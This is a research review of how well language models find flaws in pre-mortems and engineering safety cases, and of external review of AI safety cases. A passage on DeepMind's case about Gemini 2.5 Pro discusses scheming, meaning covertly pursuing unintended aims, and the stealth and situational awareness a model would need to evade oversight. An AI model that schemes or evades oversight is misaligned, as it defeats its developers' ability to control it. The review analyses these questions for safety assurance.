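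*AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* comes closest to checking a model's help against a real outcome. In this experiment, 348 people with experience of business strategy watched pitch videos from two technology startups on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. They listed pros and cons for each and chose the one they expected to do better. Some could consult a GPT-4o chatbot that had transcripts of the videos. The startup that made a water filter bottle had raised its money, delivered on time and reached shops, while the one that made a charging and storage device for power sockets had done none of these.

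People with the chatbot covered more kinds of consideration, such as costs and competition, but made fewer points about each. They chose the successful startup 65% of the time, compared with 58% for people without the chatbot, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with the chatbot also reported more information overload and felt less ownership of their analysis. A team may be less inclined to act on a list of risks that it doesn't feel is its own.

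Everyone judged the same pair of startups, so the result may not apply to other choices. The experiment also tested lists of pros and cons rather than pre-mortems. It scored people's choices but did not assess whether the weaknesses they listed had caused the charging device to fail.

Originality is also hard to judge without outcomes. In the Govers study, raters found the risks produced by chatbot teams with AI help about as novel as other teams' risks. In the comparison of essays on *New York Times* debates, models working together missed about a third of the arguments that only one person had made. A failure that only one person foresees may be an insightful warning or a mistake, and a novelty rating does not show which.

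No study seems to have followed real projects to see whether the failures predicted in a model's pre-mortem occurred. Researchers could do this with projects that have a fixed end date. At the start, the team would write its own pre-mortem, and a model would write another. The researchers would keep the model's list sealed, because a manager who read it might prevent a predicted failure and make a good warning look like a false alarm. When the project ended, people who had seen neither list would record what had gone wrong. The researchers could then count how many of those problems were on each list, and how many of the predicted failures had not occurred.

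Using completed projects would be quicker, but a model's training data may include their outcomes. The startup experiment avoided this problem by excluding companies that its chatbot already had information about. Researchers could also avoid it by using unpublished projects from an organisation's own files, provided they gave the model only the documents that existed when each project began.

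## Searching engineering safety cases for flaws

A safety case divides an argument into separate claims, each with its own support, so an AI critic can attack them one at a time, whereas a pre-mortem has to explain how a whole plan failed. Engineers have published some safety cases together with the defeaters they found, so researchers can compare a model's objections with theirs. Most of the models in these comparisons are now several generations old, so their success rates are mainly of historical interest. Even with newer models, it is still hard to tell a good objection from a bad one.

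### From a safety case to a list of defeaters

One of the most widely used examples comes from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Its Large Hadron Collider has a protection system that must dump an unstable beam of particles before the beam damages the machine. The public safety case for this system contains 105 potential defeaters. One fragment concerns a message between two parts of the system, the interlock system, which withdraws the beam's permit to circulate, and the dumping system, which then removes the beam:

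- **Claim:** The interlock system tells the dumping system within 100 microseconds that the beam has lost its permit.
- **Argument:** Engineers consider each foreseeable way in which the message could fail or arrive late.
- **Published defeaters:** The loop that carries the message is damaged. The message takes longer than 100 microseconds. A controller loses power. A controller does not hear about a beam loss within 70 microseconds of its detection.

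Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues, in *Using GPT-4 Turbo To Automatically Identify Defeaters In Assurance Cases*, removed the defeaters from this fragment and eight others, then asked an OpenAI model to find them. They proceeded as follows:

1. **Turn the diagram into text.** Safety cases are often diagrams. The researchers typed each element on its own line, with a label, its wording and the label of the element it connects to.
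2. **Explain the notation.** A standing instruction told the model what claims, evidence and inferences are, and which kind of defeater applies to each.
3. **Add an example or background, or neither.** The example was a claim that a light turns on, with the defeater that the bulb might be faulty. The background came from the paper that described the system.
4. **Ask for defeaters element by element.** The model had to examine each line, decide whether anything could defeat it, and answer in the same format.

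The instruction distinguished three kinds of defeater, which the infusion pump from the first section can illustrate. A rebutting defeater challenges the claim that the pump never exceeds the set dose, for example, because a worn valve could let extra drug through. An undermining defeater challenges the evidence from the bench tests, for example, because the meter that recorded the doses was badly calibrated. An undercutting defeater challenges the inference from that evidence to the claim, like the earlier objection that the tests all ran on mains power.

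Some published defeaters take little insight to find. The second one in the CERN fragment, that the message takes longer than 100 microseconds, just negates the claim. A model can produce an objection like that for any claim without any information about particle accelerators.

### Early match rates

*Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* proposed in 2023 that models could look for defeaters. In the first test of the idea, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2023) asked the model 22 questions about the notation, such as what kinds of defeater exist. Two researchers rated its answers 1.40 on average, on a scale from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect). This showed that the model knew the notation, but not that it could use it well.

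The same team then got weaker results on the nine published fragments. The table compares two measures: an automatic score for how closely the model's defeaters resembled the published ones, and the judgement of two people who knew the notation well.

| Prompt | Similarity to published defeaters (1 is identical) | Reviewers' rating (1 is totally reasonable, 5 is unreasonable) |
|---|---|---|
| No example, no background | 0.63 | 4.72 |
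| One example, no background | 0.64 | 2.94 |
| Background only | 0.57 | 4.00 |
| One example and background | 0.60 | 3.89 |

The reviewers strongly preferred the defeaters that the model wrote after seeing one example, although the similarity score hardly changed. A defeater can use the right technical terms and still make no sense, so measuring similarity of wording is a poor substitute for reading it. Background information about the system helped when the model had no example but hurt when it had one. The test used only nine fragments, eight of them from the same safety case, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

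*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) describes another early study, in which researchers asked a model for defeaters to 58 propositions from the collider's safety case. Human assessors classed each result as a complete match, a partial match or no match with the published list, and the model "completely identified more than half of all defeaters". Under this scoring, a model gets no credit for finding a real flaw that the engineers missed. It also gets full credit for a match that only negates the original claim.

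Deciding what counts as a match also takes judgement. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) had ChatGPT and Google's Gemini search the report of an engineering project called Hardens for defeaters. ChatGPT's defeater was that checking an oversimplified model of a system may conceal real defects. Gemini's named the particular model and listed timing, environmental conditions and hardware failures as omissions. An assessor could reasonably count these as one defeater or two, but only Gemini's is specific enough for an engineer to know where to look.

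### Concrete objections and confirmed ones

Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024) went beyond matching and asked the developers of two safety cases whether GPT-4's objections were right. One was the CERN case, and the other covered adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The researchers gave GPT-4 nine fragments of the cases and used three kinds of prompt: one with background information, one asking for generic doubts and one asking for challenges specific to the context. GPT-4 produced 171 objections, called defeaters, or about 19 per fragment.

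Reviewers scored each defeater on what the flaw was, where in the argument it lay and why it mattered. A score of 0 meant that this part was missing or did not follow the required form, 1 that it was generic, and 2 that it was specific and reasonable. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, give two examples, paraphrased here:

| Defeater | What | Where | Why |
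|---|---|---|---|
| **Cruise control:** It is uncertain how well the radar and machine-learning system keeps a safe distance. Nobody has analysed its inner workings, so its failures may be impossible to predict or prevent. | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **CERN:** The argument relies entirely on one monitoring system to detect beam losses, and assumes that it always gives timely warnings. | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The cruise control objection gives a sensible reason but doesn't identify which claim it disputes. The CERN objection identifies a specific claim, but the reviewers found its reason too broad because any component might fail.

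*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reports that about 52% of the defeaters (roughly 89) were concrete on all three counts, and only about 5% were too irrelevant or incoherent to repair. The developers confirmed 25% (roughly 43) as reasonable doubts or errors in the argument. At least half of the concrete defeaters therefore failed to convince the developers.

The people who judged the objections had built the safety cases, so confirmation bias may have led them to reject some valid ones. The 25% also counts both reasonable doubts and actual errors. A developer can agree that a doubt is reasonable and then resolve it in a sentence, so the figure does not measure how many serious flaws the model found.

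### Models as reviewers

Reviewing a safety case involves more than looking for defeaters, and Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (November 2025) tested four models on this wider task in *LLMs as Judges*. The models reviewed four safety or security cases, including one for a pump that lets patients control their own pain relief and one for software that predicts the movements of other road users. They applied four criteria from a standard for such cases: whether a reader can follow the argument, whether its structure is correct, whether it is clear and complete, and whether anything defeats it.

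The researchers tried three kinds of prompt. The plainest described the criterion, and a longer one also broke the review into steps: identify an issue, describe it and suggest a fix. The longest added a case that a person had already reviewed. With five runs of each combination, the models wrote 960 reviews. Two assessors agreed on guidelines using a sample, and one of them then rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). These are the ratings for the fourth criterion, which includes the search for defeaters:

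| Model | Informative, plain prompt | Informative, longest prompt | Useful, plain prompt | Useful, longest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.65 | 1.30 | 4.55 | 3.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.95 | 1.20 | 3.85 | 3.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.00 | 1.10 | 3.40 | 3.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.85 | 1.20 | 4.15 | 3.55 |

With step-by-step instructions and an example, the reviews were almost perfectly informative but only moderately useful. As with the basketball forecasts in the previous section, the objections could be detailed without being important.

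In the pump's safety case, a claim labelled G3 stated that the designers had dealt with the risk of giving too much of the drug, but the case offered no evidence or argument for it. DeepSeek-R1 noticed the gap and suggested adding test results or a hazard analysis. The case also mistakenly used the label G3 for a claim about giving too little of the drug, and that claim did have supporting evidence. Gemini reported both claims as unsupported, though only the first was. An engineer can check either objection by glancing at the diagram, so finding gaps in the structure is a good task for a model even if it makes mistakes.

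Objections about missing information were less helpful. The safety cases referred to outside documents that the researchers did not have and so could not give the models, and the models reported these references as problems. Engineers who had read the documents would have found these objections a waste of time. To get a useful review, a team has to supply the documents the case relies on as well as the case.

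All four models also missed some undeveloped claims, and none reliably found every duplicated label. If a model flags nothing in part of a case, that is therefore no evidence that the part is complete. Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of the flaws in each case, so they could not calculate what share the models missed.

### When expert reviewers disagree

Without such a list, researchers depend on experts to say which objections are good, and the experts may not agree. Rohlinger and colleagues examined the scores that two reviewers gave the defeaters from the study by Viger and colleagues. They used Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two people's agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

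κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the two people agreed. The chance level, pₑ, is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each kept the same number of 0s, 1s and 2s but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 if they always agree, 0 if they agree at the chance level, and negative if they agree less often.

The "why" scores for the 75 cruise control defeaters show how it works:

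| Score | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Chance that both give this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | (1 ÷ 75) × (1 ÷ 75) = 0.000 |
| 1 | 19 | 24 | (19 ÷ 75) × (24 ÷ 75) = 0.081 |
| 2 | 55 | 50 | (55 ÷ 75) × (50 ÷ 75) = 0.489 |

The last column sums to 0.570, the agreement expected by chance. The reviewers agreed on 42 of the 75 defeaters, or 0.560, which is about as often as chance would predict. Kappa is therefore (0.560 − 0.570) ÷ (1 − 0.570), or −0.024.

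Both reviewers gave so many 2s that chance alone would produce a lot of agreement, which makes a high kappa harder to reach. Even so, they disagreed on 33 of 75 defeaters while using almost nothing but two scores. They did better on the other parts, though no kappa exceeded 0.442:

| Safety case | What | Where | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.383 | 0.442 | −0.024 |
| CERN | 0.167 | 0.329 | 0.147 |

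Agreement was highest on where the flaw lay, probably because a reviewer can check whether a defeater names a claim that appears in the safety case. Judging whether the reason behind a defeater is specific or generic depends more on what the reviewer knows about the system.

Experts do not always disagree this much. The two raters of GPT-4 Turbo's defeaters in the study by Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.54, although they used a different scale and judged different defeaters. Models are no more consistent with one another. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the four models also rated the quality of the safety cases. Their average ratings were all between 2.5 and 3.75 out of 5, but they gave low marks in different places. Their agreement on Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15.

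This disagreement makes the published success rates less certain, since other reviewers might have counted more or fewer than 52% of the defeaters as concrete. In practice, if one engineer sorts a model's objections before the rest of the team sees them, whether a serious objection reaches the team may depend on who does the sorting.

### Training a grader on disputed judgements

Rohlinger and colleagues tried to make the sorting more consistent by automating it. They used BERT, an early language model, to turn each defeater into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. They then trained a classifier to predict the "what" and "why" scores from these numbers. One version also used how closely the defeater's wording resembled the claim it attacked and the rest of the safety case.

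The researchers trained the grader on 74 defeaters, all but three of which the reviewers had agreed on. They tested it on 92 defeaters, most of which the reviewers had disputed. They counted a score as right if it matched either reviewer's, and by that standard the grader's average F1 (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) was 0.84.

This test was easy to pass because the reviewers gave almost every defeater a 1 or a 2 for these two parts, so when they disagreed, one of them had nearly always given a 2. Based on the published counts, a grader that always answered 2 would have matched at least one reviewer 83% to 96% of the time, depending on the safety case and the part being scored. The trained grader came close to doing this, since 169 of its 184 scores were 2s.

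The grader's agreement with each reviewer was mostly close to chance. Kappa was 0.34 with each reviewer on what was wrong with the cruise control case, but between −0.09 and 0.10 in the other six comparisons. Rohlinger and colleagues report that their method improved agreement by about 40% compared with agreement between the two reviewers, but they had chosen the test defeaters because the reviewers disagreed about them, which lowered the human figure. On the cruise control "why" scores, for instance, the reviewers' kappa was −0.024 for all the defeaters and −0.50 for the test set.

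A better classifier would not solve the problem, because the disputed defeaters have no known correct score. If one expert scores a defeater 1 and the other scores it 2, a grader can side with either, but the scores don't show who is right. Training only on scores the experts agree on avoids this only if experts agree on the clear cases. On the cruise control "why" scores, they agreed no more often than chance predicts, so some of those agreements may have been coincidences.

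A grader of this kind could still give the same objection the same score every time. That would make the sorting more consistent, but the grader would also repeat its mistakes in every project that used it. To test a grader's accuracy, researchers need defeaters whose importance they can establish independently, such as flaws that later caused an accident or flaws they planted in a sound safety case.

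### The critique from NASA

Graydon and Lehman, who work on safety-critical aircraft systems at NASA, doubted that any of this research had shown models to be effective. They found 14 works on using language models to write or assess such arguments. Six proposed using the models to generate defeaters, and only eight of the 14 described any study of whether their method worked.

One of their doubts is that a model that matches a published defeater may be recalling it, because the studies often used safety cases published before the models' training ended. Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues acknowledge this risk, since papers from 2023 documented all nine of their fragments and GPT-4 Turbo's training data extended into that year. They note that they converted the fragments into a new format that the model was unlikely to have seen, but this only partly addresses the risk, because a model can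 recognise a familiar argument in a new layout.

The examples were also small. The cases in the study by Yu and colleagues had between 24 and 76 elements, whereas the safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. A flaw in a case of that size may consist of two contradictory assumptions hundreds of pages apart, and success on a short fragment is little evidence that a model would detect it.

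Graydon and Lehman also question whether many published defeaters are objections to an argument at all. Some are ordinary hazards, such as a power failure, which engineers already have established methods for finding. All four defeaters in the CERN fragment are of this kind, since each describes a way equipment might fail. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes defeaters from hazards on the grounds that defeaters target weaknesses in the argument. But one of its own examples is that unexpected wind shear could endanger a small drone, which a hazard analysis ought to find as well. The battery objection to the infusion pump is different, because it shows that the tests do not support the claim even if the battery works perfectly. Studies that count both kinds together cannot show how much a search for defeaters adds to the safety analysis engineers would do anyway.

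Checking a model's objections is supervision, a different task from thinking the argument through, and nobody knows how well people do it. Graydon and Lehman regard the thinking as the hard part of the work and worry that automation will tempt people to skip it. Bloomfield, who is more favourable to using models, shares some of this concern. Guidance for the British nuclear industry treats a safety case as a way for an organisation to show that it understands its system, and Bloomfield suggests that people sometimes gain this understanding because writing the case is a struggle. If a model removes that struggle, they might produce a better document but understand the system less well.

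Graydon and Lehman suggest an alternative to using language models. If a model has learned common patterns of defeaters from its training data, someone could write those patterns down as a checklist. The question "Did the tests cover every power source?" would have caught the pump's battery problem, and on a checklist it would come up in every review. Bloomfield's trial gives some support to this idea. ChatGPT and Gemini missed the defeater that Bloomfield considered most important but found the general class it belonged to, which is roughly what a good checklist would have provided. A model should have the advantage of being able to apply the general question to the details of a particular system, but neither model did so for this defeater.

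### What the proponents reply

Viger presents the model as an aid to engineers who are also searching for defeaters themselves. It generates questions for them to answer, and is meant to compensate for their blind spots, limited time and confirmation bias about their own designs.

The main evidence for this is a study in which eight practitioners used GPT-4's defeaters while developing safety cases. They added about 32% of the defeaters to their cases and found them clear and easy to review. People alone identified about 23% of the defeaters in the study and the model alone about 30%, which suggests that each found defeaters the other missed. The practitioners considered the model most useful as a check after their own first pass, the same order that worked for the teams assessing AI products in the previous section.

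This answers part of the critique, because practitioners who add an objection to a case they are developing presumably think it is relevant, whether or not it resembles something in the model's training data. But Viger's account describes no comparison group of engineers working without the model, and the practitioners might have found the same defeaters with a checklist or another hour's thought. Adding a defeater to a safety case also doesn't show that the system became safer.

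No later study seems to have measured how well safety engineers find flaws with and without a model. Yu and colleagues cite 2025 work by Diemert and others, who proposed a way to weigh the risks and benefits of each use of a model and called for common standards for evaluating such tools. Chen, Deng and Du describe an experiment with a tool called Trusta, but it helps people create assurance cases, and writing an argument faster does not necessarily make someone better at finding its flaws. The nearest comparison comes from outside engineering, where Recchia and colleagues found that non-expert freelancers did no better with a model's list of points to investigate.

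In a fair test, researchers would plant flaws in a safety case and give it to engineers who had never seen those flaws. One group would search unaided, one with a checklist and one with a model, all for the same length of time. The researchers could then count the serious flaws each group found and the sound claims it wrongly rejected. The checklist group would matter because engineers with a model may do better than unaided engineers but no better than engineers with two pages of standard questions.

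### Sorting good objections from bad

Viger also argues that a model's mistakes do little damage in this task, because a false defeater makes engineers too cautious, whereas a false statement that a system is safe could lead to an accident. This is true of a single false defeater, but engineers have to deal with every defeater on the model's list.

Suppose an engineer needs ten minutes to judge each defeater (an invented rate). Judging the 171 from the study by Viger and colleagues would take 28.5 hours and yield about 43 that the developers confirm, or one for every 40 minutes of work. The review is worthwhile if some of the 43 are serious, but not if most are minor and it takes time away from a difficult part of the design. Bloomfield lists swamping among the drawbacks of using models this way, and warns that the exercise is "somewhat addictive" and can displace actual thinking. Almost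 anything can count as a defeater, so there is no natural point at which to stop listing them.

False doubts can also lead indirectly to false confidence. An engineer who has dismissed 128 weak objections may dismiss the next one too quickly. A regulator who sees that the team answered 171 objections may assume that few serious flaws remain, like the board in the earlier office lease example.

Bloomfield tried to estimate how many flaws remain by using a method that ecologists use to count fish. They tag and release one catch, then check how many fish in a second catch have tags. If two searches find n₁ and n₂ defeaters and have m in common, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ ÷ m. For example, if two models each find 30 defeaters and 15 are on both lists, the estimated total is 60, and 15 of those would be on neither list. From the ChatGPT and Gemini lists, Bloomfield estimated a total of about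 70 defeaters, or about 30 when counting only the most important ones.

Bloomfield offered these figures as speculation, and they are probably too low. The method assumes that the two searches are independent, but models trained on similar data tend to find the same defeaters. The calculation cannot account for defeaters that both models are likely to miss. If similar training accounts for five of the 15 shared defeaters in the example, independent searches would have had ten in common, and the estimate would rise from 60 to 90.

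The burden of sorting is easier to bear if engineers do not have to repeat it. Safety cases change as systems do, and a team that reviews a new version often cannot tell why its predecessors dismissed an objection. Gohar and colleagues drew on 46 papers to design a standard record for each defeater, the Defeater Card, which covers what, when, who, where, why and how. An invented card for the infusion pump might read:

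| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What | Every bench test ran on mains power. |
| When | The objection arose in the review of version 2 of the safety case. |
| Who | An AI critic raised it, and the electrical engineer checked it. |
| Where | It affects the step from the bench tests to use on a ward. |
| Why | A low battery might change the speed of the motor. |
| How | Run 200 hours of tests on battery power, and repeat them if the battery changes. |

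A card also records the reasons for rejecting an objection, so that an auditor can disagree with them. Gohar and colleagues have applied the cards to two systems but have left user studies for later. Filling in 171 cards would take longer than reading the list, so a team could write full cards for the objections it accepts and a single line for each one it rejects. If the pump's manufacturer changes the battery three years later, the engineers will know which tests to repeat, even if all the original reviewers have left.

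## Reviewing safety arguments about AI systems: how able are AI critics?

AI developers have begun writing safety cases for their own models, and their claims are often narrower than "this model is safe". In 2025, Google DeepMind published a case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Arguing from inability avoids the harder task of proving that the model has the right aims. In simplified form, the argument runs:

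- **Premise 1:** A model with the wrong aims could cause severe harm only if it had both situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans.
- **Premise 2:** Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
- **Conclusion:** Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm, even if it had the wrong aims.

Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing, and situational awareness is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as where it is running. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so a critic has to challenge at least one of them. DeepMind supported Premise 1 with published research and its own analysis of possible threats, and Premise 2 with tests on tasks that stand in for the real abilities.

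### Why these arguments are hard to check

Outsiders have reviewed few safety arguments about AI systems. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) say in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that they knew of only one close precedent for that review, the reviews of Anthropic's risk reports by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models.

Experts also disagree about what counts as good evidence. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers doubted survey evidence in one of Anthropic's reports because METR's research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. They also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI substantially speeding up AI research before fully automating it.

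AI systems keep changing while their safety arguments are being reviewed. Anthropic's report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so METR noted that neither the report nor the review applied to the newer Claude Mythos Preview. DeepMind expected its safety case to hold for immediate successors within four months, and the outside review took three months. The case also relies on models lacking some abilities that developers are trying to improve, because a model that understands its situation and plans well is a more useful product.

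### Six reviewers and three months

The six people who reviewed DeepMind's case each spent about one day a week on it, or roughly four months of one person's work in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The review went broadly as follows:

1. **Read alone.** Each reviewer wrote down doubts before hearing anyone else's.
2. **Check the scope and structure.** The team examined the purpose, definitions and logic, and whether the argument followed the rules of a standard notation for claims, arguments and evidence.
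3. **List defeaters branch by branch.** Two reviewers examined every element of the argument. Each took one branch, then criticised the other's work.
4. **Model the system.** The team drew its own diagram of the deployed system and worked out how it could cause severe harm.
5. **Test the support.** Reviewers read the cited sources, looked for counter-examples and weighed the test results.
6. **Argue the opposite.** The team built three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against assumptions the safety case depends on.

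Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, much as a devil's advocate would. They do not describe using a language model at any step, and their paper includes only a general note that any use of generative AI in the manuscript followed ethical guidelines. They would have known that a language model could be used as a critic, since one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had already tried ChatGPT and Gemini in that role on an engineering project.

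When the reviewers pooled their notes from the first reading, they already had many of the concerns they would later develop, and those with more experience of AI and safety assurance had spotted more. At the end of the project, the team found several good early doubts that nobody had followed up, including the objection that the case treats the ability to scheme as all or nothing when a model might have it in part.

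### What the reviewers found

The reviewers first had trouble establishing what DeepMind was claiming. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so they chose their own threshold of a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. DeepMind described the model as "almost certainly incapable" of such harm in the abstract, but wrote in the diagram of the argument that the model "could not" cause it. The reviewers were also unsure whether DeepMind had used the case to decide whether to release the model or had written it as research.

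The reviewers cited two accidents as evidence against Premise 1. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. In both accidents, however, ordinary checks failed to stop one bad change that involved no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

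CrowdStrike is the better counterexample, since Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. DeepMind could also reply that mistakes get past the checks only occasionally and by luck, which a model intent on harm could not count on. The accidents show that severe harm can happen without great stealth, but not how likely that is.

On Premise 2, the reviewers asked how much more probable the test results would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They rated the results as moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show these abilities on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the abilities that matter in real use. Invented numbers show how the same results can support one claim better than the other, starting from 50% confidence in each:

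| Claim | Chance of failing the tests if the claim is true | Chance of failing if it is false | Confidence after the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do tasks like these | 95% | 20% | 83% |
| The model lacks the ability in real use | 95% | 60% | 61% |

The second claim gains less support because a model that fails these tests could still have the ability when given tools, memory and more information. The reviewers' diagram of the deployed system had eleven components, and DeepMind had tested only one, the language model itself. The reviewers did not publish their own probabilities because they considered them too subjective. They reported that the exercise made them examine the evidence from several angles but that its results were not directly useful.

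The reviewers judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, which may be too strict if DeepMind meant it as research. They had no list of known flaws to compare theirs with, so we can't tell what share they found. At least five of the nine gaps in their summary concern something missing or unclear, such as the system's boundaries or the purpose of the case. A good checklist would probably have caught most of those, but finding the CrowdStrike example took more thought.

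### Which steps an AI critic could take on

The reviewers did not test a model on any of these steps, but what each step required suggests how an AI critic could help:

| Step | What an AI critic could do | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| First reading | List doubts within minutes | The varied experience of six people |
| Scope and structure | Flag undefined terms, unsupported claims and wording that changes between text and diagram | Little, if it has the whole document |
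| Defeaters | Draft objections to every element, then have a separate copy criticise them | A reliable way to tell which ones matter |
| Cited sources | Compare each source with the claim it supports | Evidence the developer has not published |
| Counter-examples | Search accident reports for cases that contradict a premise | Judgement about whether an accident is a fair comparison |
| Model of the system | Draft a general diagram | Access to the real permissions, tools and oversight arrangements |
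| Acceptable risk | Set out the considerations | The authority to decide, and responsibility for the result |

Access depends partly on what the developer provides. The human reviewers didn't have DeepMind's hazard analysis or a model of its system either, so they spent much of their time building substitutes. They wrote that with closer contact with the developer, they might have quickly rejected the case and asked for the missing documents. An AI critic could provide that first rejection on the day the developer finishes a draft.

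A developer could list the critic's early doubts and check at the end that somebody has dealt with each one. This would keep doubts from being lost without requiring the model to judge which are important. But the critic's usefulness for finding the most serious flaws depends on how well it can judge an argument.

### Early experiments on model critiques

In an early experiment at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to criticise short summaries of texts (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game. People who saw model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. Some summaries contained a misleading error that writers had planted at the researchers' request, and people with critiques found the intended flaw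 50% more often.

Some of the model's help replaced people's own searching. People with help took about as many critiques from the model as unaided people found on their own. If unaided people found 10 flaws, people with help found about 15, roughly 10 from the model and only five of their own. They might have found some of the model's 10 anyway, so this does not prove that they searched less carefully.

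The models also had to write a critique even when a summary was perfect, so a person had to decide whether each critique was valid. Two years later, McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to critique code. It helped people find more bugs but also reported bugs that did not exist. Both experiments used models that are now very old, and newer ones write much better critiques.

Saunders and colleagues assumed that checking a critique is easier than finding the flaw oneself, just as a bug is easier to confirm once someone has pointed to the line, and that reasoning still applies. A reader can confirm the point about the video game by looking at the story, but someone who reads that DeepMind's tests may not reflect real use still has to work out, mostly alone, whether that is true.

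The researchers also found signs that models could detect flaws they did not mention. A model's ability to write critiques did not clearly catch up with its ability to judge whether an answer contained a flaw. A short list of objections from an AI critic may therefore omit flaws that the critic can detect. One easy precaution is to ask the model separately whether the argument contains a serious flaw and, if it answers yes, to ask for more objections.

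### A local error and the whole argument

Finding a local error is a different task from judging whether a whole argument holds. A reviewer can confirm by reading two sentences that DeepMind's abstract and diagram are inconsistent. But to decide whether the inconsistency matters, the reviewer has to know what the conclusion depends on and whether another part of the argument makes up for the weakness.

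For example, a reviewer might show that DeepMind's stealth tests are worthless. That would not defeat Premise 2, which requires only one of the two abilities to be missing, because the tests of situational awareness might still be sound. But a convincing counter-example to Premise 1 would defeat the argument no matter how well DeepMind had run its tests, so it may do more damage than a long list of correct objections.

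In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) separated these questions by having experts rate objections to short texts. The experts scored each objection from 0 to 1 on centrality (whether it attacks something the text depends on), correctness and several other qualities, then gave it an overall rating. One text is a supposed derivation of a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. Another is an argument for approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like, partly on the grounds that voters need not be strategic.

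| Objection | Centrality | Correctness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aunt Dahlia:** The premise about what she believes already contains an "ought". | 1.00 | 0.00–0.20 | 0.00–0.05 |
| **Aunt Dahlia:** The premise that all her beliefs are true is partly a moral claim. | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95–1.00 |
| **Approval voting:** Voters still have to think strategically. | 0.33–0.50 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.27–0.35 |

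The first objection targets the central point of the argument but is wrong, because anyone can report what Aunt Dahlia believes without agreeing with her. The voting objection is correct but affects only one of several reasons for the system. Claude Opus 4, an older Anthropic model, gave the first objection 0.9 for strength and 1.0 for correctness. The strength score fits an objection that would be devastating if true, but the model did not check carefully enough whether it was true.

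Newer models are better at this. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) describes an expanded collection of 1,461 objections to 560 texts, some of them about risks from advanced AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because the experts disagree with one another, the highest practical score is about 85.

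This test makes up 60% of the index, and the rest comes from questions on decision theory and checks on whether a model's beliefs are consistent. For example, a model should never rate two things both being true as more probable than one of them alone. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in August, 73.6 against an estimated ceiling of about 91. Scores had been rising steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would begin to approach the ceiling on rating objections about a year later.

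These scores may overstate how well models judge arguments. Cooper and colleagues warned that in an earlier version of the collection, model-written objections were disproportionately weak, while their own long objections were almost always strong. A model could therefore do fairly well by recognising who had written an objection. An AI critic sorting its own list would not have that clue, because every item would be in the same style.

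### Choosing between safety proposals

Another test from August 2026 removed most such clues, and models did much worse. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Judging a proposal, like reviewing a safety case, means weighing a whole argument without an answer key. The reviewer has to consider whether the problem matters, the method would work and the result would be useful.

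Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as why defences that score well in tests fail against new attacks in real use. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals from 1 to 5. For each question, four of the researchers scored the proposals independently, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

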